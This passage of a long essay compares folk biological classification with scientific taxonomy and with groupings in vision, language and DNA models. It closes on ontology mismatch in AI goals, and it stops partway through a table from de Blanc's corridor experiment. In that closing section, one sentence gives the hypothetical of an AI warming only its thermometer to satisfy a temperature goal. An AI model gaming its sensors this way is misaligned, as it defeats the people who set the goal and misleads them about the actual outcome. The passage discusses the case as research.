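Such figures depend on which names researchers count. Boster describes how Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven reversed their conclusion about the plant names of the Tzeltal Maya. In 1966 they examined 200 names for the smallest categories, those with no subdivisions. Only 34% of these names corresponded to a single species, while 41% covered more than one species and 25% covered only part of one. They initially concluded that Tzeltal names did not correspond to botanical species in any predictable way.

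By 1973 Berlin and his colleagues had looked at much the same data again and decided to compare names at a different level. Botanists put sweet corn, pop corn and dent corn in one species, so the first method counts three names that fail to match. If the unit is "corn", there is one name and it matches. They now found that folk categories corresponded strongly with scientific ones, and that folk taxonomies around the world had a similar structure.

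Researchers called the new unit the folk generic, a middle level of names such as oak, robin and pine, below "tree" and "bird" and above "white oak". They had good reasons to choose it, since people use these names most often and children learn them first, but it is also the level at which folk and scientific categories match best.

Atran, Medin and Ross (2002), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, give a reason for the good match. In any one place, a genus of large animals or flowering plants often has only one species. If a valley has a single kind of bear, the name "bear" matches both a species and a genus. Ancient Greek and Roman naturalists dealt with only five or six hundred species and did not systematically distinguish genus from species. European botanists needed that distinction when explorers brought home thousands more species. The gaps between groups are obvious in one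 valley, but new species fill them as the collection grows. Similarly, image and text models no longer gave the same nearest neighbours when researchers enlarged the collection from a thousand items to millions.

### Sorting birds without names

Names are a coarse record of what people find alike, so Boster, Berlin and John O'Neill also used people's disagreements over names. They asked Aguaruna and Huambisa people in Peru to name each of a set of bird specimens. If people often gave two specimens the same names, they were in effect confusing them. People mostly confused birds that scientists class as close relatives. The match was weaker for songbirds, the largest and most recently diversified order, than for other birds such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers.

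In 1987 Boster repeated the comparison with American undergraduates who had no training in zoology and did not know South American birds. They sorted 15 songbirds and 15 other birds into piles until the piles formed a complete tree. Boster chose the two sets to have the same structure in the scientific classification. The students agreed considerably with the Peruvians and the scientists, though again less well about songbirds. Because the students had no names for these birds, this is the best evidence that people can reach similar groups without sharing a vocabulary.

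People may have agreed only because the birds could hardly be grouped any other way. If every feature leads to the same groups, as with the gull, then agreement reveals little about how people think. Boster and Roy D'Andrade tested this by reversing the usual procedure of numerical taxonomy. They took 16 measurements of each bird's size and colour, and calculated which weights would best reproduce the groups that people had already made. Students, Peruvians and scientists had relied on the same features as one another, and all of them had switched to a different set for songbirds.

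The result would have been better evidence for realism if people had used different features and still reached the same groups. Boster's explanation is that natural selection shaped human perception to pick out the most informative features. This may well be true, but it means that the students' and ornithologists' groupings are not independent evidence. Atran, according to Ludwig, made the same objection.

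### Horses and tapirs

In *The Tree of Life* (1997), López and colleagues compared how students at the University of Michigan and elders of the Itza' Maya in Guatemala sorted the mammals of their own regions. In early trials the researchers asked the Itza' to put similar animals together, with discouraging results. One person might pair horses with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, while another paired tapirs with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals.

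The researchers then asked which animals "go together by nature", and the Itza' produced groups much like those of other cultures. They put the horse with the tapir, as zoologists do, although the horse is a domestic animal that they don't eat and the tapir is wild game that spends much of its time in water. The new wording did not significantly change how American students grouped the animals. A pluralist would point out that the Itza' evidently had more than one way to classify animals, and that the researchers kept the question whose answers looked like a taxonomy.

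Atran and colleagues summarise this and similar studies, in which Maya, Menominee and other American groups sorted mammals, reptiles, birds, trees, palms and fish into piles. The researchers turned the piles into taxonomic trees with the same averaging rule that Sokal and Michener had used on bees. The taxonomic trees had an average correlation of 0.75 with scientific classifications at the level of names like "oak" and "dog", but only about 0.5 when higher levels were included.

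Much of the remaining difference had obvious causes. The Itza' group swallows with swifts because they look alike, and coral snakes with vipers because both are venomous. They also group bats with birds. But usefulness alone does not explain their categories, because they also name many plants they have no use for.

People can also share the same groups but reason from them differently. Researchers asked Michigan students and the Itza' to suppose that one new disease affects coyotes and wolves, and another affects coyotes and cows, and to say which was more likely to affect all mammals. The students overwhelmingly chose the disease of coyotes and cows, since it had already appeared in two very different animals. The Itza' showed no such preference, and on some questions they leaned the other way. American park workers, asked similar questions about trees, gave answers more like those of the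 Itza'. Practical knowledge of living things seems to matter as well as culture.

### The older checklist fits better

Realists think folk and scientific categories match because both reflect the world's real divisions. If so, the match should improve as biologists get closer to the true evolutionary tree. Sceptics think the match comes from human perception, in which case it should get worse as biologists rely more on DNA and less on visible traits.

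In *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, Wilson and Kemp (2024) tested these predictions on bird names in three unrelated languages: Anindilyakwa from Australia, Tlingit from Alaska and Zapotec from Mexico. They used two editions of the same world checklist. The 1974 edition relied mainly on birds' appearance and behaviour, while the 2023 edition also drew on genetic methods.

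Counting the names that matched exactly did not separate the two. The 1974 edition captured 71% of the Anindilyakwa names, 88% of the Tlingit names and 75% of the Zapotec names, and the 2023 edition did about as well. Wilson and Kemp therefore took every pair of birds and tried to predict whether the two had the same name. They used the birds' distance apart in each checklist, their distance in an evolutionary tree, and the difference between them in 11 body measurements, such as mass and beak length. They scored each method by the Bayesian information criterion,

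$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln L$$

where *L* is the probability that the method gives to the actual names, *n* is the number of observations and *k* is the number of quantities fitted to the data. A lower score is better.

| Predictor | Anindilyakwa | Tlingit | Zapotec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 checklist | 2,678 | 485 | 1,593 |
| 2023 checklist | 2,774 | 528 | 1,604 |
| Body measurements | 2,984 | 609 | 1,938 |
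| Evolutionary tree | 3,085 | 686 | 2,060 |
| 1974 checklist and body measurements | 2,396 | 439 | 1,478 |

In all three languages, the evolutionary tree was the worst single predictor of which birds share a name. Eleven body measurements, the sort of data a pheneticist would have used, did better even though they leave out colour. Adding them to the 1974 checklist also improved its predictions. For example, Anindilyakwa speakers use one name for the little eagle and the whistling kite, which the checklist places in different families. The predicted probability that the two share a name was 0.39 from the checklist alone and 0.66 with the measurements added.

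This is fairly strong evidence for the sceptic. The scores probably exaggerate it somewhat, because they are calculated as if each pair of birds were an independent observation, although every bird appears in many pairs. A later version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* reaches the same conclusions with seven languages.

Some cases also support the realists. The Iban people of Borneo have long distinguished two kinds of Marang tree that botanists treated as one, and a recent genetic study confirmed the distinction.

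### Experts as a ceiling

We shouldn't expect folk categories to match scientific ones perfectly, because scientists don't fully agree with one another. The University of Utah's *Why lists of worldwide bird species disagree* reports that a team led by Monte Neate-Clegg compared four checklists of the world's birds and found that they agreed on 89.5% of species. One disagreement is over the northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, which is a single species on one list but is split into an eastern and a western species on another. An earlier study of birds of prey found agreement on only 68% of species.

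Most of these disputes are about where one species ends and the next begins. Populations separate gradually, and two bird populations on different islands may look identical after millions of years apart. Ornithologists can't test whether these birds would breed together in the wild, because the two populations never meet.

The 89.5% figure is only a rough ceiling for figures like Diamond's 85%, since a folk name can match a genus as well as a species. It is also out of date. *AviList*, a unified checklist launched in June 2025, recognises 11,131 species and settles more than 1,000 disagreements between the earlier lists. Two of the four lists have stopped making their own taxonomic changes. Agreement among ornithologists will rise sharply, but mainly because they have decided to share a list.

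### The odd one out

To compare networks with people, researchers use a task much like Boster's example of the gull. They show people three photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object, and ask which is least like the other two. The researchers don't specify how the objects should be alike, but the third picture provides some context. A dolphin and a salmon belong together when the third picture is a lorry, but if it is a shark, people may choose the dolphin as the odd one out. Using many different trios partly answers Goodman's complaint that similarity means nothing until someone specifies in what way things are similar.

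Researchers can give a network the same test without requiring it to interpret the question. They calculate the similarity between its representations of each pair among the three pictures, and count the picture outside the most similar pair as its choice. Random guessing would match a person's answer one time in three.

Hebart compared 162 vision models with people, using 50 dimensions from each model. Models whose dimensions reappeared more often in other models also predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. Hebart then split each model's dimensions into two halves by how often they reappeared in other models. The half that reappeared more often predicted 42% of people's choices, and the other half predicted 37%.

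These scores are much less impressive than the correlation. Because people don't always agree about the odd one out, earlier work on the task estimated the best achievable score at about 67%. The universal half gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to that ceiling, and the other half about a tenth. Each half has only 25 dimensions, so a complete model may do better. The models most similar to other models are also the most similar to people, but their similarity to people is still limited.

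Hebart also recruited online raters to say whether the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension shared a kind of object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The raters could find no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions involved a recognisable kind of object or concept. Yet the universal dimensions contributed no more than the others to the similarities a model computes, so a person who understood only the universal ones would miss a large part of how the model compares things.

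Other studies have found different mixes of shared and unshared dimensions. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner et al., 2025) studied a small set of networks and found that visual properties dominated their dimensions more than meaning did. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from a language model and a model that also takes images. The judgements yielded 66 dimensions that people could mostly interpret and that clustered objects much as people do. Where these models differed from people, they tended to rely more on an object's category and less on its appearance.

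### Above and below the middle

Folk and scientific categories match best at the level of categories such as oak and robin, and less well at broader levels. Whether networks follow the same pattern depends partly on which level of the hierarchy counts as the middle, and psychologists and anthropologists have disagreed about that.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch looked for the level at which categories are most informative. When people listed the features that members of a category share, they gave about three for furniture, nine for tables and ten for kitchen tables. Most of the increase comes between furniture and table, so Rosch called the level of "table" the basic level. For living things, Rosch expected the basic level to include maple and trout, but students at Berkeley treated tree and fish as basic.

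Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, tested this in another way by telling people that all members of one category had an unfamiliar property, such as an enzyme or a disease, and asking whether a wider category would have it too. Both American students and the Itza' were confident about extending a property to all oaks or all trout, and much less confident about extending it to all trees or all fish. The students therefore expected important biological properties to be shared among oaks, even though similar students had recognised only "tree".

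Vision models, like folk classifications, can miss biological groupings above the middle level, such as mammals. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2025) found that vision models failed to capture people's full hierarchy, from poodle to dog to mammal, and often missed the broader groupings. This is understandable, because photographs of a bat and a whale give little visual indication that both animals are mammals. Among folk classifications, the Itza' class bats with birds, and Anindilyakwa has no word for birds alone, but one that covers birds, bats and most insects.

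Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected much of this. They trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, then used it to adjust the representations of other models. The adjusted models matched people better at several levels of the hierarchy. They also performed better on other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images. The improvement on tasks that don't involve imitating people suggests that human groupings are more than a local habit, but the evidence is weaker because people also chose those tasks.

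*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with the results of classic experiments from the 1970s, in which people sorted items into categories such as furniture and birds and rated how typical each item was. The models reproduced the broad categories fairly well but did much worse on typicality, such as people's sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.

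Boster's work on birds suggests one reason why machine and human judgments of typicality may differ. The Berkeley students' typicality ratings depended more on how many related species a bird had than on how often it appeared in their surroundings or in writing. Songbirds seemed typical because there are so many kinds of them. A model trained on text learns a great deal about which words occur together, but that may be a poor guide to how many species each group of birds contains.

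The evidence from biology and from neural networks agrees only in part. Folk taxonomies and vision models both depart from the expected groupings at higher levels, where members of a category may look very different. Language models do well at those levels, probably because writers often state that a whale is a mammal or that a chair is furniture. All three have trouble at finer levels. Peruvians, students and scientists agreed less about songbirds, ornithologists disagreed about closely related populations, and language models missed distinctions between members of a category. Agreement at the middle level may be overstated because researchers test that level most. THINGS, for example, consists of categories that Hebart describes as basic-level, so it is better suited to finding agreement about dogs than about mammals or poodles.

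### How far labels explain the match

People can have the right categories without knowing much about what is in them. Boster cites studies in which American students could list maple, oak and elm as kinds of tree but often could not recognise these trees. Coley and colleagues suggest that such students can infer from the names which level of classification matters. The name "red oak" implies a kind of oak, but "oak" doesn't contain the word "tree", so someone who has only heard the words can guess that oaks are a distinct kind of thing.

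A language model has read a great deal of human writing, so its agreement with people about whales and furniture is weak evidence that it found those categories for itself. The case is less clear for vision models. Many learned from pictures with human labels or captions, but Boster's students grouped unfamiliar birds without names, so a network might also be able to group things without labels.

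In one of Hebart's controlled comparisons, 25 networks had the same design and training pictures but different tasks. Those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that learned simple image-processing tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal ones. A task built on human categories therefore does push networks towards dimensions that other networks share. In another comparison, of nine networks trained on the same collection, those that learned from captions had slightly less universal dimensions than those that used only the pictures, but the difference could have been due to chance.

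Both comparisons concern agreement between networks, and neither directly tested whether labels make a network more like people. Leaving out labels also doesn't remove human influence, because people still choose the training pictures. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, that choice would explain the remaining agreement. Four networks in Hebart's study differed only in their training pictures, and the one trained only on faces was the least universal.

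Hebart used the models' dimensions to predict activity in part of the visual system of two macaques as they looked at THINGS pictures. Models with more universal dimensions predicted this activity better, with a correlation of 0.74, and the universal half of each model again predicted better than the other half. Macaques don't have human language, so language can't be the whole reason that networks and brains agree. But their eyes and visual systems are much like ours, so these results can't show whether a very different animal would form the same groups.

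Hebart also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements. The training made eight of them more universal and improved the models' predictions of both human choices and macaque activity. This suggests that people and networks share some structure that further training can strengthen, but the result depends on whose judgements the training uses. Rosch's typicality ratings came from Berkeley students, and Atran and colleagues report that Americans who know a lot about living things reason more like Maya villagers than like American students.

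## Which categories gave way when machine and human groupings parted

When a network's groupings differ from people's, training it on human similarity judgements moves its groupings toward theirs. But in biology, when calculations from anatomy or DNA contradicted a familiar group, taxonomists usually gave up the group or kept its name only for everyday use.

### What survived

Fish is the best-known category that cladists reject, because it leaves out the land vertebrates that descended from fish. They reject the traditional category of reptiles for the same reason, since it leaves out birds, the closest living relatives of crocodiles. Some zoologists kept the word "reptile" and extended it to include birds. Others use it loosely, as everybody uses "fish".

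Birds, mammals, beetles and flowering plants all remained accepted groups. Bats did too, despite a serious challenge. In 1986 the neuroscientist Jack Pettigrew argued, from the nerve connections between eye and brain, that large fruit bats were more closely related to primates than to other bats. DNA comparisons later grouped all bats together again, though they also showed that some small bats are more closely related to fruit bats than to other small bats.

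The groups that survived tend to have features no other living animals have, such as feathers in birds, or milk and three middle-ear bones in mammals. Several of the groups that didn't survive are defined by a feature their members lack. A fish is roughly a vertebrate without legs, and an invertebrate is an animal without a backbone. Animals often lack a feature because their early ancestors lacked it too, so lacking it can't show that two animals share a recent ancestor.

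Shared features can mislead too. Zoologists used to put European moles and African golden moles in one order of insect-eating mammals. Both dig and have tiny eyes and powerful front limbs. DNA shows that golden moles are more closely related to elephants than to European moles.

Whales lost their place as a separate order of mammals when DNA comparisons in the 1990s put them inside the even-toed hoofed mammals, with hippos as their closest living relatives. Linnaeus had moved whales out of the fish in 1758, and zoologists had then given them their own order. For much of the twentieth century, palaeontologists had traced them to a group of extinct hoofed meat-eaters with similar teeth. Some of the best evidence for the new grouping came from stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, because two lineages are very unlikely to acquire the same insertion at the same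 place by chance.

In 2001, two teams described early fossil whales that still had hind legs. Their ankle bones had the double-pulley shape typical of even-toed hoofed mammals. Living whales have no ankles, so nobody could have used this feature to build the DNA trees. The ankle bones therefore matched a new prediction from the DNA grouping, as a realist would hope.

The order's name is still unsettled. Giraffes belong to this order, and the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *Report on the Implementation of the Concerted Action for the Giraffe* (2025) uses the name Artiodactyla, while the full title of *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, a genetic study of giraffes, uses Cetartiodactyla.

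### The Archaea

Microbiologists once divided life into eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, and prokaryotes, which were defined by the lack of one. In 1977 Carl Woese and George Fox found that prokaryotes included two very different kinds of organism.

They compared ribosomal RNA, a molecule that every cell uses to build proteins. They couldn't yet read the whole molecule easily, so they cut it up with an enzyme, read the fragments, and worked out how much of the two organisms' lists overlapped:

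$$S_{AB}=\frac{2N_{AB}}{N_A+N_B}$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of letters in each organism's fragments of six letters or more, and $N_{AB}$ is the number in the fragments they share. This is a similarity coefficient much like those of Sokal and Sneath. Ordinary bacteria mostly scored around a quarter with one another and a tenth or less with yeast, plants and animals. Four methane-producing microbes, which everyone had classed as bacteria, scored between about a quarter and a half with one another but only about a tenth with ordinary bacteria, no higher than with yeast.

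Woese and Fox proposed a third primary division of life, which Woese and others later named the Archaea. Overall similarity in one molecule revealed a group that experts with microscopes had missed. Other traits, including the unusual chemistry of archaeal cell membranes, supported this grouping.

Mayr accepted that the Archaea were a real group but thought they didn't deserve such a high rank. In a 1998 exchange with Woese, he argued that archaea and bacteria have much the same cell organisation, and that the step from either to eukaryotes was far greater. Woese answered that Mayr's biology was about what people can see, and so about the last billion years of evolution, whereas most of the history of life is microbial. More sequences couldn't have settled this, because the two men wanted ranks to record different things, as Mayr's school and the cladists had in their dispute over reptiles.

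Since 2015, biologists have found archaea that seem to be our closest microbial relatives, and most recent trees place eukaryotes on a branch inside the Archaea. If those trees are right, a strict cladist has to count people as archaea or stop treating Archaea as a group, as with fish.

### A number for every rank

The Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB) tries to replace arguments about rank with a calculation. In 2018 Donovan Parks and colleagues built a tree of bacteria from 120 proteins that nearly all of them have. They then gave every fork in the tree a value between 0, at the root, and 1, at the living species:

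$$\mathrm{RED}=p+\frac{d}{u}(1-p)$$

Relative evolutionary divergence (RED) assigns a new fork in the tree the value *p* + (*d*/*u*)(1 − *p*). Here *p* is the value of the previous fork, *d* is the length of the branch between the two forks, and *u* is the average distance from the previous fork to the living species beyond the new one. If *p* is 0.4, *d* is 1 and *u* is 3, the new fork gets 0.4 + (1/3)(0.6) = 0.6.

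Parks and colleagues took the median value for each rank and generally required groups of that rank to lie within 0.1 of it. If the median for families were 0.75, a group at 0.6 would be too old to be a family. This changed the classification of 58% of nearly 95,000 genomes. The genus *Clostridium*, which includes the bacteria that cause tetanus and botulism, split into 121 genera in 29 families.

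Some of these changes correct mistakes about descent, since many species placed in *Clostridium* were not each other's closest relatives. Others only reflect the cut-off, because the band's width of 0.1 is a human choice and a wider band would have kept more of the old names.

For species, GTDB generally uses a cut-off of 95% average identity between genomes, which has more support. In 2018 Chirag Jain and colleagues compared about 90,000 genomes and found very few pairs with between 83% and 95% identity, which suggests a real gap. Critics replied that the gap could be a result of uneven sampling, because microbiologists have collected some species, especially those that cause disease, far more heavily than others.

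Medicine hasn't always adopted the machine groupings. GTDB places *Shigella*, a cause of dysentery, inside *Escherichia*, a genus of common gut bacteria. Doctors still report *Shigella* because they need to know which patients have dysentery.

### When a program finds too many species

When classifying animals, biologists have sometimes rejected the program's grouping and kept the familiar category. A standard way to detect species from DNA is the multispecies coalescent, a model that traces copies of a gene back to their common ancestors. In a population that interbreeds freely and has 2*N* copies of a gene, the chance that two copies have no common ancestor in the last *T* generations is about $e^{-T/2N}$. If a barrier has completely separated two groups for *T* generations, copies from opposite sides cannot have a common ancestor within that time.

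A biologist can therefore compare one copy from each side for each of *n* unlinked genes. If the two sides were really one population, the chance of finding no recent ancestor for any of the genes would be

$$e^{-nT/2N}$$

Suppose that 2*N* is 20,000 and that a river separated two groups of beetles 2,000 generations ago. With ten genes the chance is 37%, so the biologist can't rule out a single population. With a hundred genes it is about 1 in 22,000, and the barrier is obvious. (Real programs have the harder job of also estimating when the ancestors lived.) But the calculation doesn't show whether the beetles would interbreed if the river dried up.

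In *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, Sukumaran and Knowles (2017) simulated speciation as a process that takes time. Populations first become isolated, and only some of them go on to become species. The standard model, the multispecies coalescent, could not distinguish the two stages and classified populations as species. Sukumaran and Knowles suggested that "multipopulation coalescent" would be a better name for it. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017), they advised checking the model's results against anatomy, ecology and behaviour.

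More data make this problem worse, as they did for Felsenstein's long branches. Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, warn that finer sampling of genomes and places will produce ever more false species. Their alternative includes human judgement in the data. A biologist marks some populations whose status is already known, and the program uses them to estimate how long speciation takes, then classifies the rest.

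*Phylogenetics in space* recounts that defenders of the standard model replied that the simulations were unfair, because the final step to a new species happened in an instant and so no method could have told species from populations. That is a reasonable defence of the software, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide how many species there are.

### Three, four or five giraffes

In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, two coalescent programs strongly supported dividing giraffes into three species, while a third program favoured five. Of those five, the southern giraffe had 12 fixed mutations of its own in the 21 stretches of DNA that the researchers examined, and the Masai giraffe had seven. The other three proposed species had none, which the researchers took as a sign that those populations had never been completely isolated.

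In August 2025 a task force of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, classified the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes as four separate species. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* replaced the earlier classification of one species with nine subspecies. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* reports that the task force started with eight lineages and considered genetics, the shape of skulls and bones, and barriers such as rivers and rift valleys. One of the studies behind the decision covered 515 skulls. Its main finding, according to the journalist Carl Zimmer (2025), was a difference in the hornlike growths on giraffes' heads. Northern animals have a tall one above the forehead, and southern ones have only a low bump.

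This is close to what Sukumaran and Knowles had recommended. But someone still had to decide how distinct a group of giraffes must be to count as a species, and the reticulated giraffe was recognized as one although the earlier study had found no fixed mutation in it. Some taxonomists still dispute the number of giraffe species, according to IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation*.

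The change matters because the four species are not equally common. Zimmer reports 68,837 southern giraffes, about half of the roughly 140,000 giraffes in Africa. IFAW, an animal welfare charity, argues that healthy southern numbers had hidden steep declines in the other three species. The Giraffe Conservation Foundation now describes those three as stable or slowly increasing.

The old classification hadn't hidden everything either. Red List assessors had already rated most of the subspecies separately:

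| Giraffe | Species since 2025 | Earlier Red List category |
|---|---|---|
| Kordofan | Northern | Critically endangered |
| Nubian | Northern | Critically endangered |
| Rothschild's | Northern (now part of Nubian) | Near threatened |
| West African | Northern | Vulnerable |
| Reticulated | Reticulated | Endangered |
| Masai | Masai | Endangered |
| Luangwa | Masai | Vulnerable |
| Angolan | Southern | Least concern |
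| South African | Southern | Not assessed |

Assessors have to redo these ratings when the groupings change. The task force merged Rothschild's giraffe, which was near threatened, with the critically endangered Nubian giraffe, so assessors now have to work out the risk to the two together. In October 2025 the Giraffe Conservation Foundation reported that separate assessments of all four species were planned for 2026. It also proposed that the countries in a treaty on migratory species amend or close their joint plan for "the giraffe" and consider a new one with actions for each species.

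### Fish in court

"Fish" remained a legal category after cladists abandoned it, and courts have interpreted the word very broadly. In 1818 New York required inspectors to check casks of fish oil. Samuel Judd, a merchant, bought three casks of whale oil without an inspection and refused to pay the penalty, so an inspector, James Maurice, sued him. The naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill testified that a whale is no more a fish than a man is. Oil traders objected on the grounds that nobody in their business who asked for fish oil expected whale oil.

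The jury took about fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. It had heard about a zoological category and a commercial one, but preferred the ordinary category, in which whales were fish. The legislature soon changed the law to exempt whale oil, which gave Judd's side the result it had wanted without requiring lawmakers to decide what a whale was.

California's bumblebee case depended on a stranger use of the word "fish". The state's endangered species law covers any "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant", so it appears to leave out insects. In 2018 conservation groups asked the state's Fish and Game Commission to protect four species of bumblebee. The commission accepted them as candidates, and farming groups, including almond growers, sued.

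In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld the commission. The judges agreed that in everyday speech a fish lives in water, but the Fish and Game Code has its own definition of "fish". The legislature added invertebrates and amphibians to that definition in 1969, when officials wanted to regulate the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins, sponges and worms.

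The judges' best evidence that the definition of fish covered land animals was the Trinity bristle snail, a land snail that the commission had listed as a rare animal in 1980. When the legislature passed the present law in 1984, it declared that every animal already listed as rare was now a threatened species. The snail was plainly not a bird, mammal, amphibian or reptile, so it could qualify only as a fish. The judges reasoned that if a land snail could be a fish, a bee could be one too.

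The farming groups had some good arguments. Lawmakers had removed invertebrates from a draft of the 1984 law, and in 1998 the state's attorney general had concluded that insects weren't eligible. The judges replied that wildlife officials had told the legislature in 1984 that the existing definition already covered invertebrates. The judges also had a duty to read conservation laws generously.

When the state's supreme court declined to review the case, its chief justice, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, predicted that some people would wrongly conclude that the court had declared bees to be fish. She noted that the US Supreme Court had once held that "seas" in a statute did not have to contain water, and had more recently held that a fish was not a "tangible object".

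By Gilmour's test, "fish" in the California code is a very poor category, because someone who knows that an animal belongs to it can predict almost nothing else about the animal's body. They can predict how the state is allowed to treat the animal, which was the purpose of the definition. A closer reading of the legislative record might show that the judges were wrong about bees, but DNA evidence could not.

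### Descent inside a DNA model

The DNA model Evo 2 can be used to test whether a network's groupings follow descent. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes it as a language model for DNA, trained on genomes from all domains of life to predict the next letter of a sequence. In 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company that had helped Arc develop Evo 2, looked for the evolutionary tree in the model's internal activity.

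*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the study, describes Goodfire's method. The researchers took more than 2,400 species of bacteria from GTDB and, for each one, fed the model 4,000-letter stretches that together covered about 5% of the genome. They recorded the activity in layer 24 of 32 over the second half of each stretch, when the model had enough context, and averaged it into one list of numbers per species. They checked whether species that are far apart on GTDB's tree also have very different lists.

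The researchers first measured the angle between two species' lists. Because the species may lie on a curved surface, where a straight line understates the distance between far-apart points, their second method linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path through the links. For the third, they trained a projection that reduces each list to ten numbers so that the angles between species match the distances on the tree as closely as possible.

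| Measure of distance in Evo 2 | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire | Correlation with the tree, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The replication found the same general pattern, but much weaker. It was a four-and-a-half-day training project on a single graphics processor. Its species came from just three portions of the training data, so they may have covered the tree unevenly. The last row is the most puzzling, because the replication tested its projection on the same species used to train it, which should have been easier than Goodfire's test on whole branches of the tree that it had held back.

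Even Goodfire's figures leave room for doubt. GTDB's tree is itself an estimate, computed from the same kind of genomes that Evo 2 reads. Related bacteria also tend to have similar proportions of the letters G and C, so a model that tracked these proportions would put relatives near one another without representing how they branched. Part of Evo 2's training data also had the organisms' taxonomic names written into the DNA at regular intervals. The replication used stretches without these labels, but the model could already have learned from the labels during training.

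Results from other models are mixed. Wu (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* that GenomeOcean, a separately trained model, has representations that correspond closely to Evo 2's. GenomeOcean learned from DNA collected in the environment, much of it from unnamed microbes, so labels are a less likely explanation for the agreement. But *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* found that existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at predicting missing parts of a protein. A model trained directly on 3,000 known trees did better. Learning to predict sequences evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will arrange them by descent.

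If Evo 2 did learn the concept of descent, it learned one that scientists use but most people don't, judging by Wilson and Kemp's bird names. But Goodfire was looking for descent and trained its projection to reproduce GTDB's tree. That method can't show where the network's tree is better, because it counts every departure from GTDB as an error.

### Chess lessons from a machine

Researchers deliberately looked for differences between human concepts and those of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022 Tom McGrath and colleagues showed that they could predict many familiar human ideas, such as which side has the stronger pieces, from the program's internal activity. Human players and AlphaZero have the same board, rules and goal, so both realists and sceptics would expect some overlap.

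Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't already have. They compared AlphaZero's activity along its preferred line of play with its activity along inferior lines, and looked for directions that separated the two. They dropped a direction if human games seemed to contain the same information or if another network couldn't learn to play better from examples of it.

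Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four top grandmasters. The concepts had no names, so the players had to learn them from examples. The players solved a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four improved. Four players is a small sample, and practice alone might explain some of the gain, but the result fits the researchers' conclusion that AlphaZero encodes chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

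Here people changed their categories, and they had good reason to. AlphaZero plays better than any human, and game results are an accepted standard for comparing the two. The jury in New York had no such standard for whale oil. The selection also favoured success, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that the student network could learn, and AlphaZero may have many more that the network couldn't.

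## What this means for teaching an AI human values

The grandmasters could use game results as a neutral test of AlphaZero's concepts, but no such test exists for human values. Suppose a town asks an AI to keep its reservoir safe to drink from. The AI has to predict what each plan would do to the water, using whatever internal variables its training produced, many of them without names. It then has to sort the predicted outcomes into safe and unsafe. The prediction uses the AI's ontology, the set of concepts in which it describes the world, while "safe" belongs to the townspeople's ontology. Someone must work out which of the AI's variables, if any, "safe" refers to. When the two sets of concepts don't correspond, this is called an ontology mismatch.

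### When a goal loses its terms

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) studied an AI that starts with a model its programmers understand and later replaces it with a better one. Suppose the programmers want a room kept at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its predictions improve but it can no longer tell which predicted states meet the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

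Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model of the world the AI uses. De Blanc rejected this because readings only stand in for what people want, and an AI could manipulate them. For example, an AI whose goal is a reading of 20 degrees can warm just the thermometer.

De Blanc's own proposal was to translate the goal. For each state *s* of the new model, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of the old one. The new state's value is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

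$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t)$$

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one from the old model to the new and one back, that make the two models' behavior match as closely as possible. If the program translates a state of the new model into the old one, takes a step there and translates the result back, it should get a state close to the one that a step in the new model would have produced. The two models should also predict similar observations.

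De Blanc tried this on an AI whose model of a corridor changes from four cells to five. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the end cells of the two models and divided the center cell of the new model about equally between the two middle cells of the old one.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
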